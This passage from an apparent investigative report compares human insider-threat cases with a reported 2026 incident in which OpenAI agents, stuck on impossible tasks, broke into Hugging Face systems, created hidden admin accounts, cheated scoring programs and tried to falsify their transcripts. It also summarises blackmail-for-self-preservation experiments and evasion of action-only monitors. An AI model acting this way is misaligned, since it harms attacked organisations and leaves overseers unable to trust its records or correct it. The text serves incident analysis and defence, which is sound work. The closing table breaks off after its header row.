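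This was still the victim's own account. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (September 2026) provides a partial check. Researchers outside both companies reconstructed some of the activity from traces the agents had left in public, and released their data. They reported behavior that nobody had described before, including attempts by agents to remove traces of their work.

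### Chain of thought as evidence of purpose

Hugging Face could see what the agents had done but had to infer why. Greenblatt and the METR staff had the agents' chains of thought, so they could revise Hugging Face's account of the motive. They used AI agents to look for the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for new participants. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 were mainly interested in the scoring program and about 30 in the solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, but the results suggest that Hugging Face was partly right that the agents wanted solutions.

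Network logs rarely show why an agent acted. The upload at 3 a.m. would look the same whether the agent was trying to cheat, following a planted instruction or backing up its work. The agent's reasoning just before the upload might show which it was doing. Of the 100 agents, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labor, which is useful evidence about whether something had steered them.

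Chain of thought can also show what an agent knew, and investigators seldom have such direct evidence of what a human suspect knew. For example, one of OpenAI's agents wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Chain of thought is text that the model produces, and it may leave out the real reason for an action. OpenAI found that its agents wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive the scoring program, but a search of their reasoning could find only the deception they had written about. Greenblatt and the METR staff noticed that agents that wanted to falsify records of their actions seemed uninterested in disguising their thoughts. One possible explanation they give is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned not to worry about who reads them. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might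 be less candid.

Recent research suggests that this evidence is becoming less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If that continues, better models will be able to leave more of their reasoning out of the record.

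An explicit plan to break into a system, followed by the break-in, is still strong evidence, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of innocence, especially for newer models. Investigators can't rely on actions alone instead, because the institute also found that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. It does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

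### Missing records and retention periods

Even unaltered transcripts can have gaps. At OpenAI, resets of the agents' sandboxes erased recent activity from some transcripts, but messages the agents had already posted on the board survived. To estimate how much was missing, Greenblatt and the METR staff picked 100 of these messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. This is a good method, but a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If they had found 91 of the actions, for example, the true share still in the transcripts could plausibly have been anywhere from 84 to 95 percent.

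The estimate also covers only activity on the board. Most of the transcripts came from a search for the board's location, which would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. OpenAI selected a smaller set by looking for signs of the intrusion itself, which makes such an omission less likely. Developers could number every episode in order and keep the list on a separate system, so that outside investigators could tell how many transcripts were missing.

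The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Their results at first seemed to show an agent falsifying a tool record before the main message board existed. They think that probably either the order or timing of events was wrong or the agent hadn't tampered with the record at all. A mistake like that could lead investigators to credit the wrong agent with inventing a technique.

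Companies also delete old logs to save money. OpenAI's investigation could look back to April 20, when an agent wrote the first stray file to the package server. An investigator who started on July 20 with only 30 days of logs would have seen agents take over the server on June 26, but not their first message on May 12. With 90 days of logs, the record would have started on April 21, one day too late to include the stray file.

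Keeping everything is expensive at this scale. If three million episodes a day each produced one megabyte of records, a year's records would take up about 1.1 million gigabytes. A developer might keep compact login and network records for a year or more, and full transcripts for a shorter time. When a serious alert arrives, responders should suspend automatic deletion and first save whatever will disappear soonest, such as the memory and files of a running sandbox.

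A missing entry is evidence that something did not happen only if the system would have recorded it and would still have the record. If a firewall keeps its logs for 30 days, they can't show whether an upload happened 40 days ago.

### Using language models to read the evidence

The transcripts that survive may be too long for people to read. Many of those from OpenAI contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. Greenblatt and the METR staff instead used AI readers, which consumed about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI provided free.

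One of these AI readers left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reported that an agent had proposed a malicious code change under an innocent-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

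Even simple counts depended on how the models searched. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. A strict search found that at least 20 percent of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser searches had found around 50 percent, but they also counted some other forms of cheating.

People can estimate how much an AI reader misses by checking a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Suppose they read 100 of the roughly 1,200 transcripts in which the AI reader found no falsified tool records, and they also find none. At the 95 percent confidence level, up to 3 percent of the unflagged transcripts, or about 36, could still contain falsified records. The true number could be higher if some of the records were falsified well enough to fool the people too.

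An ordinary search program is more reliable than a language model for questions with exact answers, such as how often an address appears. When a question calls for judgment, another developer's model may catch some of the first model's errors, especially if the first model is related to the suspect. Hugging Face points out that running a model on its own machines kept the stolen credentials in its logs from leaving the company. But any model that reads an attacker's data may come across instructions the attacker planted there, so a person should check the original entries before anyone acts on the model's findings.

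## What insider threat models explain about people and about agents

When the records leave more than one suspect, investigators also consider who was likely to have done it. If the 3 a.m. upload could have come from Dana or from an agent in a job that Dana launched, they will ask whether Dana had debts, had quarreled with a manager or was about to leave. Insider threat models organize such questions. Researchers based these models on studies of people, so some parts don't work when the suspect may be an agent.

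### CERT's models of different crimes

Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide*, present the work of Carnegie Mellon's CERT division, which has studied insiders since 2001. They define an insider as an individual who has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets. The harm may be deliberate or accidental. CERT treats different kinds of harm separately because the people, motives and timing differ:

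| Harm | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Sabotage | A technical employee with a grievance, often acting after losing the job |
| Theft of intellectual property | An engineer, scientist or salesperson who takes work they helped create, shortly before moving to a new job |
| Fraud | An employee, often in a junior post, who uses ordinary access to make money, sometimes for years |
| Unintentional harm | Someone who loses a laptop, sends a file to the wrong person or falls for a fraudulent email |

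The sabotage model is the most detailed. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) started from 150 insider computer crimes and modeled 30 cases of sabotage closely. In the model, an employee expects something, such as a promotion or the freedom to use a system as they like, and doesn't get it. The employee starts to behave badly, the employer responds with sanctions, and the sanctions deepen the grievance. Meanwhile, the employee sets up ways into the system that managers don't know about, such as a hidden account. An employer that trusts its staff may watch them less, see fewer warning signs, and take the lack of signs as a reason for more trust.

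By 2021, CERT had collected more than 3,000 incidents in which a court had convicted the insider or found them liable. The most common stressors on record were dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245), far ahead of new financial problems (33). But these counts depend on public records, so the ranking partly reflects which stressors are easiest to document. Court files usually record when someone left a job but may not include a private debt.

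### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe how a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one. Their path has four elements, which tend to build up in this order:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group.
2. Stressors, such as a bereavement, a bad performance review or money trouble.
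3. Concerning behavior that colleagues can see, such as security violations or arguments at work.
4. A poor response by the organization, which may ignore the behavior, investigate it badly, or dismiss the person so abruptly that it provokes an attack.

A later description from CREST, a British center for security research, adds "crime scripts", the sequences of steps that insiders follow.

Shaw and Sellers support the path with published studies of offenders. In one, 92 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. In another, 80 percent had already come to their employer's attention for concerning behavior.

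These percentages describe people who got caught, so they don't show how many harmless employees have the same history. If nine in ten harmless employees have also had a bad review, a stressful job or a falling-out with a colleague, the 92 percent figure gives almost no reason to suspect someone who has. If only one in ten has, such experiences are about nine times as common among spies as among harmless employees. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever act on them, but the studies they cite don't report how common these experiences are among harmless employees.

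Studying only caught insiders can also be misleading about insiders themselves. Of 24 convicted American spies in one study, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Drinking may make people more likely to spy, but it may also make spies more careless and so easier to catch. A sober, well-liked employee who copies files for years without being noticed would not appear in such a study.

Many investigators use a simpler test and ask who had the motive, opportunity and capability. This checklist isn't based on any particular dataset. In a training system, it often rules out few people, because hundreds of researchers may have both the access and the skill to copy a model. The case then depends entirely on motive, which is easy to invent once there is a suspect.

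A related model, the fraud triangle, replaces capability with rationalization, meaning how people justify a crime to themselves. It grew out of Donald Cressey's *Other People's Money* (1953). The book drew on interviews with imprisoned embezzlers, so it too lacks a comparison with honest employees.

### What carries over to agents

The concept of opportunity applies almost unchanged to agents as well as people, because it depends on what an account can access, not on who uses it. CERT's advice to look for access that nobody approved also applies to agents. The administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created served the same purpose as a saboteur's hidden account, and an investigator can search for both the same way.

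An agent's capability is easier to measure than an employee's, because a developer can test the model. But testing one agent can underestimate what a group can do. Greenblatt and the METR staff concluded that the agents at OpenAI together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

The parts of the model about concerning behavior and poor organizational response also apply to agents. Shaw and Sellers list inattention and poor communication between offices among the reasons employers miss warnings. That explanation applies unchanged to OpenAI's failure to tell its leaders about the message board.

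The danger of a clumsy response is different for people and for agents, though. An abrupt dismissal can turn an employee into a saboteur. The agents that started work after OpenAI's July repairs had no reason to resent the repairs, and most of their predecessors' messages were gone. But they had a new message board by the day after evaluations resumed, because many of them still had tasks they could not complete.

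Debt and grievance have no obvious counterpart in agents. Greenblatt and the METR staff classified the motives of 100 agents. Besides getting the scorer and solutions, these motives included getting credentials or shared infrastructure (66 agents), exploring in case something useful turned up (44), and helping other agents (21). Resentment was not among the categories. An investigator who waits for signs of a grudge could clear the agent too soon.

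CERT's crime patterns also fit these agents poorly. *Insider IT Sabotage*, in The CERT Guide to Insider Threats, defines sabotage as using information technology to direct specific harm at an organization or an individual. OpenAI's agents brought down a server, but as a side effect of heavy use. Fraud is closer, since the agents wanted a passing score they had not earned and were preparing false records to get it. But a fraudster usually keeps the proceeds, whereas some of these agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked.

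That willingness makes agents hard to deter. A person may hold back because they fear losing their job or going to prison. One agent at OpenAI approved a risky experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath", meaning it could never recover its target, and the volunteer decided to go ahead. The agents did respond to the possibility that their transcripts would be checked, but mainly by working on ways to falsify them.

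Interviews also work less well with agents than with employees. An employee may remember the incident, but a fresh copy of a model usually doesn't, so its explanation is a guess based on whatever transcript the interviewer provides. Interviewing the model is still useful for learning how it tends to behave.

Investigators of human cases often learn a lot from colleagues. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of financial-sector attacks that found someone else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31 percent of cases. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents knew about the attack, but Greenblatt and the METR staff found none that tried to alert a human. The few that considered it tended to decide that it wasn't part of their task or that they had no way to report. Some reported problems to the message board instead.

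### Task pressure as a stressor

The nearest counterpart to a stressor is probably task pressure, which arises when an agent can't complete a task by permitted means and keeps trying. OpenAI's figures fit this. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved, and agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part.

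The agent that founded the main board shows how pressure and opportunity can combine. It discovered that it could create folders on the package server, whose names could carry messages to other agents, but at first it used this only to try to cheat. About seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible because the program it was attacking discarded the output it needed. It now had a strong reason to seek help, and it used a folder name to ask other agents.

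ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible. Only 198 tasks went unsolved, so if they are right, models must have found correct answers to at least 70 impossible tasks in some way other than the intended one. The estimate may also be too high, and some of the 198 may be possible but very hard.

OpenAI's figures also don't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of exposure. An agent with an unsolvable task runs longer, so it has more time to come across the board. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of finding the board in any given hour, whether or not its task is solvable. The chance that it has found the board is about 10 percent after five hours and about 64 percent after 50 hours. Participation would therefore rise with running time even if pressure had no effect.

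A developer could separate the two by giving some agents a solvable version of a task and others an unsolvable version, with the same time limit, and comparing how often each group broke the rules per hour of work. A third group could get the unsolvable version and permission to report it as broken. If that group broke the rules much less often than the group that had the unsolvable version without permission, the pressure would come largely from having no acceptable way to stop.

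Training is the closest thing an agent has to a predisposition. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the models in the July incident. Training also made the main model persistent, which is useful when a task is difficult but risky when it is impossible.

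Unlike an employer, a developer can study the agents that did nothing wrong. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched on ExploitGym never used the main board, so OpenAI could compare their tasks, budgets and models with those of the agents that used it. The outside investigators could not make this comparison properly because most of their transcripts came from agents that had used the board, the same problem as studying only convicted spies.

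In the 3 a.m. case, investigators should check whether the agent's task had a solution, whether a necessary file was missing, and how long the agent had been trying. An impossible task would make the agent a more plausible suspect, much as debts would make Dana a more plausible suspect. But it wouldn't prove the agent sent the data, since an intruder could have used the same sandbox while the agent was stuck.

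### The Agentic Misalignment experiments

Anthropic had already tested how models respond to the threat of losing a job, which is closer to a human stressor. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon. It also learned that the executive was having an affair, but nobody told it to use this information.

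Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive canceled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In another scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched the models' assigned goal. In a third, more extreme scenario, they could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life, and most did so in at least some runs.

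The researchers also tested the models with and without two pressures, a threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's. For some models, either one was enough to produce harmful behavior. With neither, the models almost never misbehaved. Researchers who study convicted insiders can't make this comparison, because they can't observe how the same employee would have acted without a stressor such as a bad performance review.

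One objection is that the scenarios were contrived. A handful of emails contained both the threat and the means of blackmail, and the model had few options besides failure and harm. A model might treat this as a story and write what would usually come next. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI scheming more broadly. They compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied too much on anecdotes and attributed too many human traits to the animals.

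Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the setups were artificial and said they knew of no such behavior in real use. One way they addressed the artificiality was to look at what Claude Opus 4 wrote about its situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence that the model was not merely playing along, though what a model writes about its beliefs may be wrong. Even if it was not playing along, we can infer very little about how often an ordinary training run will go wrong from a rate of 96 percent in a scenario designed to provoke blackmail.

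Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on tests of this kind but often recognized them as tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some of the misbehavior returned.

Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested a remedy from human insider programs by giving ten models in the blackmail scenario a channel for raising concerns, with a guaranteed pause and independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from about 39 percent to about 1 percent. That is encouraging, given that some of OpenAI's agents saw no way to report what they had found. But the experiment used the same fictional company, so it doesn't show that agents with impossible coding tasks would use such a channel.

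The 2026 incidents weaken the objection that models cause serious harm only in contrived stories. OpenAI's test included impossible tasks by accident, and nobody designed it to tempt agents into attacking another company. But the agents also behaved differently from the models in Anthropic's experiments. Some accepted the end of their own runs to help the group, often because they thought they had already lost their chance of passing. One agent asked the others about emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied, even though agents on the board were breaking into other organizations' systems at the time. Pressure to complete the task explains this behavior better than a wish to survive or a general readiness to harm people.

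### Whether to call an agent an insider

In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer argue that AI can be an insider. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and apply the definition to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". An organization trusts an agent by giving it access to valuable things, and the agent may use that access for purposes the organization did not intend. Outsiders can manipulate an agent, as they can recruit an employee. Martin and Mercer also think the same broad defenses apply to AI as to human insiders, including checks before granting access and monitoring afterward.

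Some of the security industry already describes AI as an insider. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise's Most Dangerous Insider* calls it a magnified version of a familiar risk. The label is practical because many companies already have an insider risk team with access to the right logs and the authority to restrict an account. Without the label, an agent's misbehavior can go unnoticed because the security team is looking for people and the research team is looking for bugs.

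The first argument against applying insider threat models to agents is that existing programs were built for people. The Defense Department definition that Shaw and Sellers use refers to a person, and CERT's refers to an individual. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation for US Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes the US government's model as "focused on human behaviors". A team trained on that model will look for unusual travel, money trouble and resentment, none of which an agent shows. Martin and Mercer themselves say it is even harder to know which early warning signs to look for in AI than in people.

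"Betrayal" also suggests that the agent accepted an obligation and then broke it, which is a lot to infer from a model's behavior. The word can draw attention away from the people who wrote an impossible task or left a shared login in place. An employer doesn't share responsibility for an employee's crime merely by providing the opportunity, but a developer chose the agent's training, task and access.

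The analogy is therefore more useful for deciding what an agent should have access to than for explaining why it acted. Attribution needs separate labels for insiders and agents because the next steps differ. Responders who record the 3 a.m. alert as an insider case may call human resources and start asking about Dana's finances. If they record it as possible misbehavior by the company's own agent, they will stop the run, save the transcript and check whether the task could be solved.

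## Cases in which insiders were caught, missed or mistaken for outsiders

Investigators have far more experience with human insiders than with agents, and they still get human cases wrong. Some have looked for an outside hacker when the culprit was a colleague, or blamed a former colleague for something a foreign government did. Other organizations never investigated because they didn't know that anyone had taken anything.

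### An employee posing as an outside hacker

Nickolas Sharp joined Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless networking equipment, in August 2018. According to the indictment, quoted in SecureWorld (2021), he was a software engineer and cloud lead with administrator access to the company's cloud servers and the highest rights on GitHub, where Ubiquiti kept its code. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, Sharp used that access to download gigabytes of confidential data.

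When Ubiquiti discovered the breach, it put Sharp on the team responding to it. In January 2021, Sharp sent the company a ransom note, posing as an anonymous hacker and demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. He also offered to reveal a hidden weakness in Ubiquiti's systems. This offer gave his colleagues a reason to look for a hole in their defenses, although Sharp had simply logged in to commit the theft.

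Sharp had also interfered with the evidence. The Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* describes how he changed log retention settings so that some cloud logs were kept for only a day, and altered file names in a way that made coworkers appear responsible.

The surviving records showed an odd pattern in which the "hacker" connected shortly after Sharp logged in. At 3:16 a.m. on December 10, Sharp used a company login to open a cloud key. About two minutes later, the "hacker" connected with the same key through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's address. On December 21, Sharp logged in to GitHub at 9:58 p.m., and the "hacker" followed a minute later.

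Two such coincidences are unlikely. If Sharp had logged in ten times a day at random moments, the chance of a login in the two minutes before an unrelated event would be about 1.4 percent, and in the one minute before it about 0.7 percent. The chance of both coincidences would be roughly 1 in 10,000. But an outsider who controlled Sharp's computer could have waited for each login and then used the same access, so the timing alone couldn't show whether the employee was guilty or had been hacked.

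At about 2:16 a.m. on December 22, Sharp's home internet connection failed and the copying stopped. Service returned at about 2:54, and within roughly a minute the copying resumed from Sharp's home IP address, with no VPN to hide it. The outage accidentally tested Sharp's involvement in the way that pausing the agents in a training run would test theirs, because the copying stopped and restarted with his connection.

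A hijacked computer in Sharp's home might have behaved the same way, but the payment for the VPN made that explanation much harder to believe. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, someone bought the subscription through Sharp's PayPal account in July 2020. When FBI agents searched his home on March 24, 2021, Sharp denied having used the VPN before the breach came to light, then suggested that someone else must have used his PayPal account. An outsider would have had to take over the PayPal account in July and the home computer in December.

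The story of an outside hacker kept spreading after investigators had lost interest in it. Days after the search, Sharp contacted journalists as an anonymous whistleblower and blamed an unknown intruder. KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, ran the resulting story and other major outlets picked it up, according to The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company*. Ubiquiti's shares fell by about 20 percent, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value. Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 and was sentenced to six years in prison that May. TechSpot reports that he called the theft an "unsanctioned security drill", but the judge didn't accept this.

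### Sabotage that looked like faulty software

Someone who damages a training run may not need to pose as a hacker, as Sharp did, because training runs so often fail on their own. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training.

The most detailed account of how this looked to colleagues is an anonymous accusation that circulated online. It describes about two months of failed training jobs and poor results that affected the work of nearly 30 people. As colleagues searched for bugs, the intern supposedly attended the meetings where they discussed what to check next, and changed the interference in response.

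ByteDance called some of the online claims seriously exaggerated, including one that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. It said its commercial products and large models were unaffected. In November 2024 it sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance told its staff that the intern had denied responsibility and blamed other interns. It did not publish the evidence behind its conclusion, so people outside the company can't judge how strong that evidence was.

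The team's first guess was sensible, because if 200 jobs a month fail for ordinary reasons, ten more will hardly stand out. Rerunning a failed job on a clean copy of the software would be more informative. If the job succeeds there every time and keeps failing on the shared cluster, the cause is on the cluster, though it may be an accidental change.

A problem that changes whenever the team discusses a repair is more suspicious, because a bug's behavior doesn't depend on what the team says. However, fixing one bug can expose another, which can look like the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the team could discuss one planned check with everyone and another with only two people. If the problem is repeatedly absent from the first check but appears in the second, someone who heard the first discussion is probably involved.

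### Thefts that no alarm caught

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. His work gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, networks and software Google uses to train large AI models. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarizes evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another.

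Ding transferred two thousand pages in a year, or about 40 a week, which is too little to trigger a detector that looks for large transfers. The destination was also one of Google's own services, and traffic from Google's network to Google's cloud is routine. The published accounts of the case don't mention an alert during those months from Facade, Google's detector for insider threats. Facade may have had little to flag, since Ding's job involved much of the technology in those pages.

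Google began questioning Ding in December 2023, after he uploaded more files while in China. He said he wanted a record of his own work. According to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*, he assured investigators that he had kept no proprietary information and signed a statement saying so, without mentioning the earlier uploads. The investigators seem to have accepted this at first.

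Days later, Google learned that Ding had presented himself at a public event in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. It cut off his access, locked his devices, and found the earlier uploads in its logs. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on days when Ding was in China. The Wire China reports that Google went to the FBI within days, and agents searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024.

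Google took about 19 months from the first upload to learn of the theft, but less than a month from its first questions to reach the right conclusion. The evidence had been in the logs throughout, and Google found it once someone had a reason to search them. Anthropic also had a reason to search when it went back through old transcripts in July 2026.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would. Judge Vince Chhabria threw them out in August because that proof was lacking, but let the theft counts stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad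 hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Lin's distinction between the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible fits this case well. The jury and the judge agreed on who took the files but disagreed about the government's role. The evidence for that role was largely Ding's pitches to investors and his application to a state-sponsored talent program, and an employee who hopes for a government's money may say much the same things as one who works for that government.

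Ding was sentenced on September 1 to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller gives as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

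The CIA learned of an insider's theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing the stolen material on March 7, 2017, 321 days after it was taken. The insider, Joshua Schulte, wrote hacking tools for the agency. After he feuded with a colleague in early 2016, managers moved him to other work and took away his administrator rights. This sequence of grievance and clumsy response fits the critical path model. On April 20, 2016, he secretly restored his access, copied backups of the agency's tools and documents, and deleted logs. He resigned that November.

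An internal CIA task force examined the failure that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released part of its report in 2020. The task force found that staff had shared administrator passwords, and that the agency had no effective controls on removable storage and did not monitor what users did on the network. It could only narrow the amount stolen to between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

The FBI soon suspected Schulte and searched his apartment about a week after the first publication, but proving the case took more than five years. An FBI specialist compared what WikiLeaks had published with successive backups and found that it matched one from early March 2016. Someone had last opened that backup on April 20, at a time when Schulte had restored his access. Investigators also recovered traces of deleted logs from his workstation.

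Investigators can, in principle, date a leak by checking which edits the stolen copy includes. If it contains a page written on March 2 but lacks a correction made on March 4, it must come from a backup made between the two. The suspects are then the people who could reach that backup, usually far fewer than everyone who ever used the system.

Shared passwords and poor monitoring still made it easier for Schulte's lawyers to argue that someone else could have been responsible for the leak. At the first trial, they pointed to a colleague whom the CIA had put on leave. The jury failed to agree on the main charges in March 2020. A second jury convicted Schulte in July 2022, and in February 2024 he was sentenced to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse material.

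### A false employee caught on the first evening

KnowBe4, a company that trains employees to recognize fraud, caught its intruder much faster. In July 2024, its chief executive reported that the company had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who turned out to be a North Korean operative. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check using an American's stolen identity and an altered photograph.

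At 9:55 p.m. on July 15, security software raised an alert about the new employee's laptop. Staff contacted the employee, who said that following a guide to fix a slow router might have caused the problem. This was plausible, since people do infect their own computers that way. Staff then asked for a phone call, but the employee couldn't take one and soon stopped replying. At 10:20, staff cut the laptop off from the company's systems.

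KnowBe4's staff suspected deliberate misuse by then but didn't know who the employee was. The company worked that out afterward with the security firm Mandiant and the FBI. It reported that no data was lost, partly because new employees start with very limited access.

The case also shows that insiders and outsiders can be hard to tell apart. The operative had a real job and a company laptop, and so was an insider by most definitions, but was an outsider who had gained that access by fraud. A search for debts or grievances in the employee's background would have examined the life of the American whose identity the operative was using.

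### The dispute over the Sony attack

The attack on Sony Pictures raised the question of whether an apparent outsider was really an insider. On November 24, 2014, employees' screens displayed a threatening image from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The attackers wiped computers and published internal emails, salaries and unreleased films. They later demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader.

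On December 19, the FBI blamed North Korea. It said that the malware resembled earlier North Korean tools and that IP addresses linked to North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the malware. Many security specialists found this evidence weak, because criminals copy each other's code and several groups can use the same hacked server.

Norse, a security company, proposed that a former Sony employee was responsible. Its analysts searched Sony's leaked personnel files for people with technical skills who had lost their jobs that spring, and looked for them online. They named a small group of possible culprits, including a woman who had worked at Sony for about ten years. The FBI heard Norse's case and was not persuaded.

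An insider seemed plausible because Sony had recently dismissed many people and the malware contained the names of Sony's internal servers, which a stranger wouldn't know. But an outsider who had spent weeks inside the network would also know them. If the names are about equally likely under both explanations, they don't help to choose between them.

The search through the personnel files has a different weakness. Suppose a company has dismissed 500 people, and 5 percent of them have the skills and have complained about the company online. Analysts will then find 25 plausible suspects even if none of them was involved. Finding such a person therefore adds almost nothing to the case unless some trace connects that person to the attack.

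More evidence that North Korea was responsible came out later. In January 2015, the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the attackers had sometimes failed to hide IP addresses that only North Koreans used. In September 2018, the Justice Department released a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The complaint connected accounts used to send deceptive emails to Sony's staff with accounts involved in other attacks, including the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Those emails gave the attackers a way in that didn't require an employee's help.

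North Korea denies responsibility, and Park has never stood trial, so no court has tested this evidence. It is still far more specific than anything published implicating a former employee. The early skeptics were right that the FBI's first statement didn't prove its case, but that didn't make it more likely that a former employee was responsible. The FBI may have had better evidence that it couldn't publish. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks for years.

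### A recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The latest case is unresolved. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. FBI agents arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the engineer was charged with secretly installing the device and that officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

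Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports allegations that the engineer, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, had no permission to enter the room or join meetings there. Cameras allegedly recorded the engineer near the room on several dates before the discovery. According to the complaint, the engineer also asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat.

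Someone allegedly used a chatbot account linked to the engineer's spouse to ask about building a recorder that runs continuously and about encrypting its memory card. Some of the questions included the unique hardware address of the device OpenAI found. On October 5, the engineer allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found an unattended bag containing the engineer's wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder.

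Some of these items are much stronger evidence than others. An employee might have many reasons to ask where the meeting rooms are, and someone who had heard about the discovery might look behind the television out of curiosity. The hardware address is much more specific, because it should belong to only one device. If the records are accurate, whoever asked those questions had handled the recorder or had its details. But the account was linked to the spouse, so prosecutors still have to show who was typing. Kanchwala mentions no charge against the spouse.

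A judge has kept the engineer in custody. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors cited "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". Those ties bear on whether the engineer might flee, but they don't show that any government was involved. After the Ding ruling, prosecutors would need direct evidence to allege that.

In this case, nobody had to ask whether an AI agent was the cause, because an agent can send data but can't plug a recorder into a television without a person's help.

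### What separated quick answers from slow ones

| Case | Access held | First signal | First explanation | Time to the right answer | Evidence that settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
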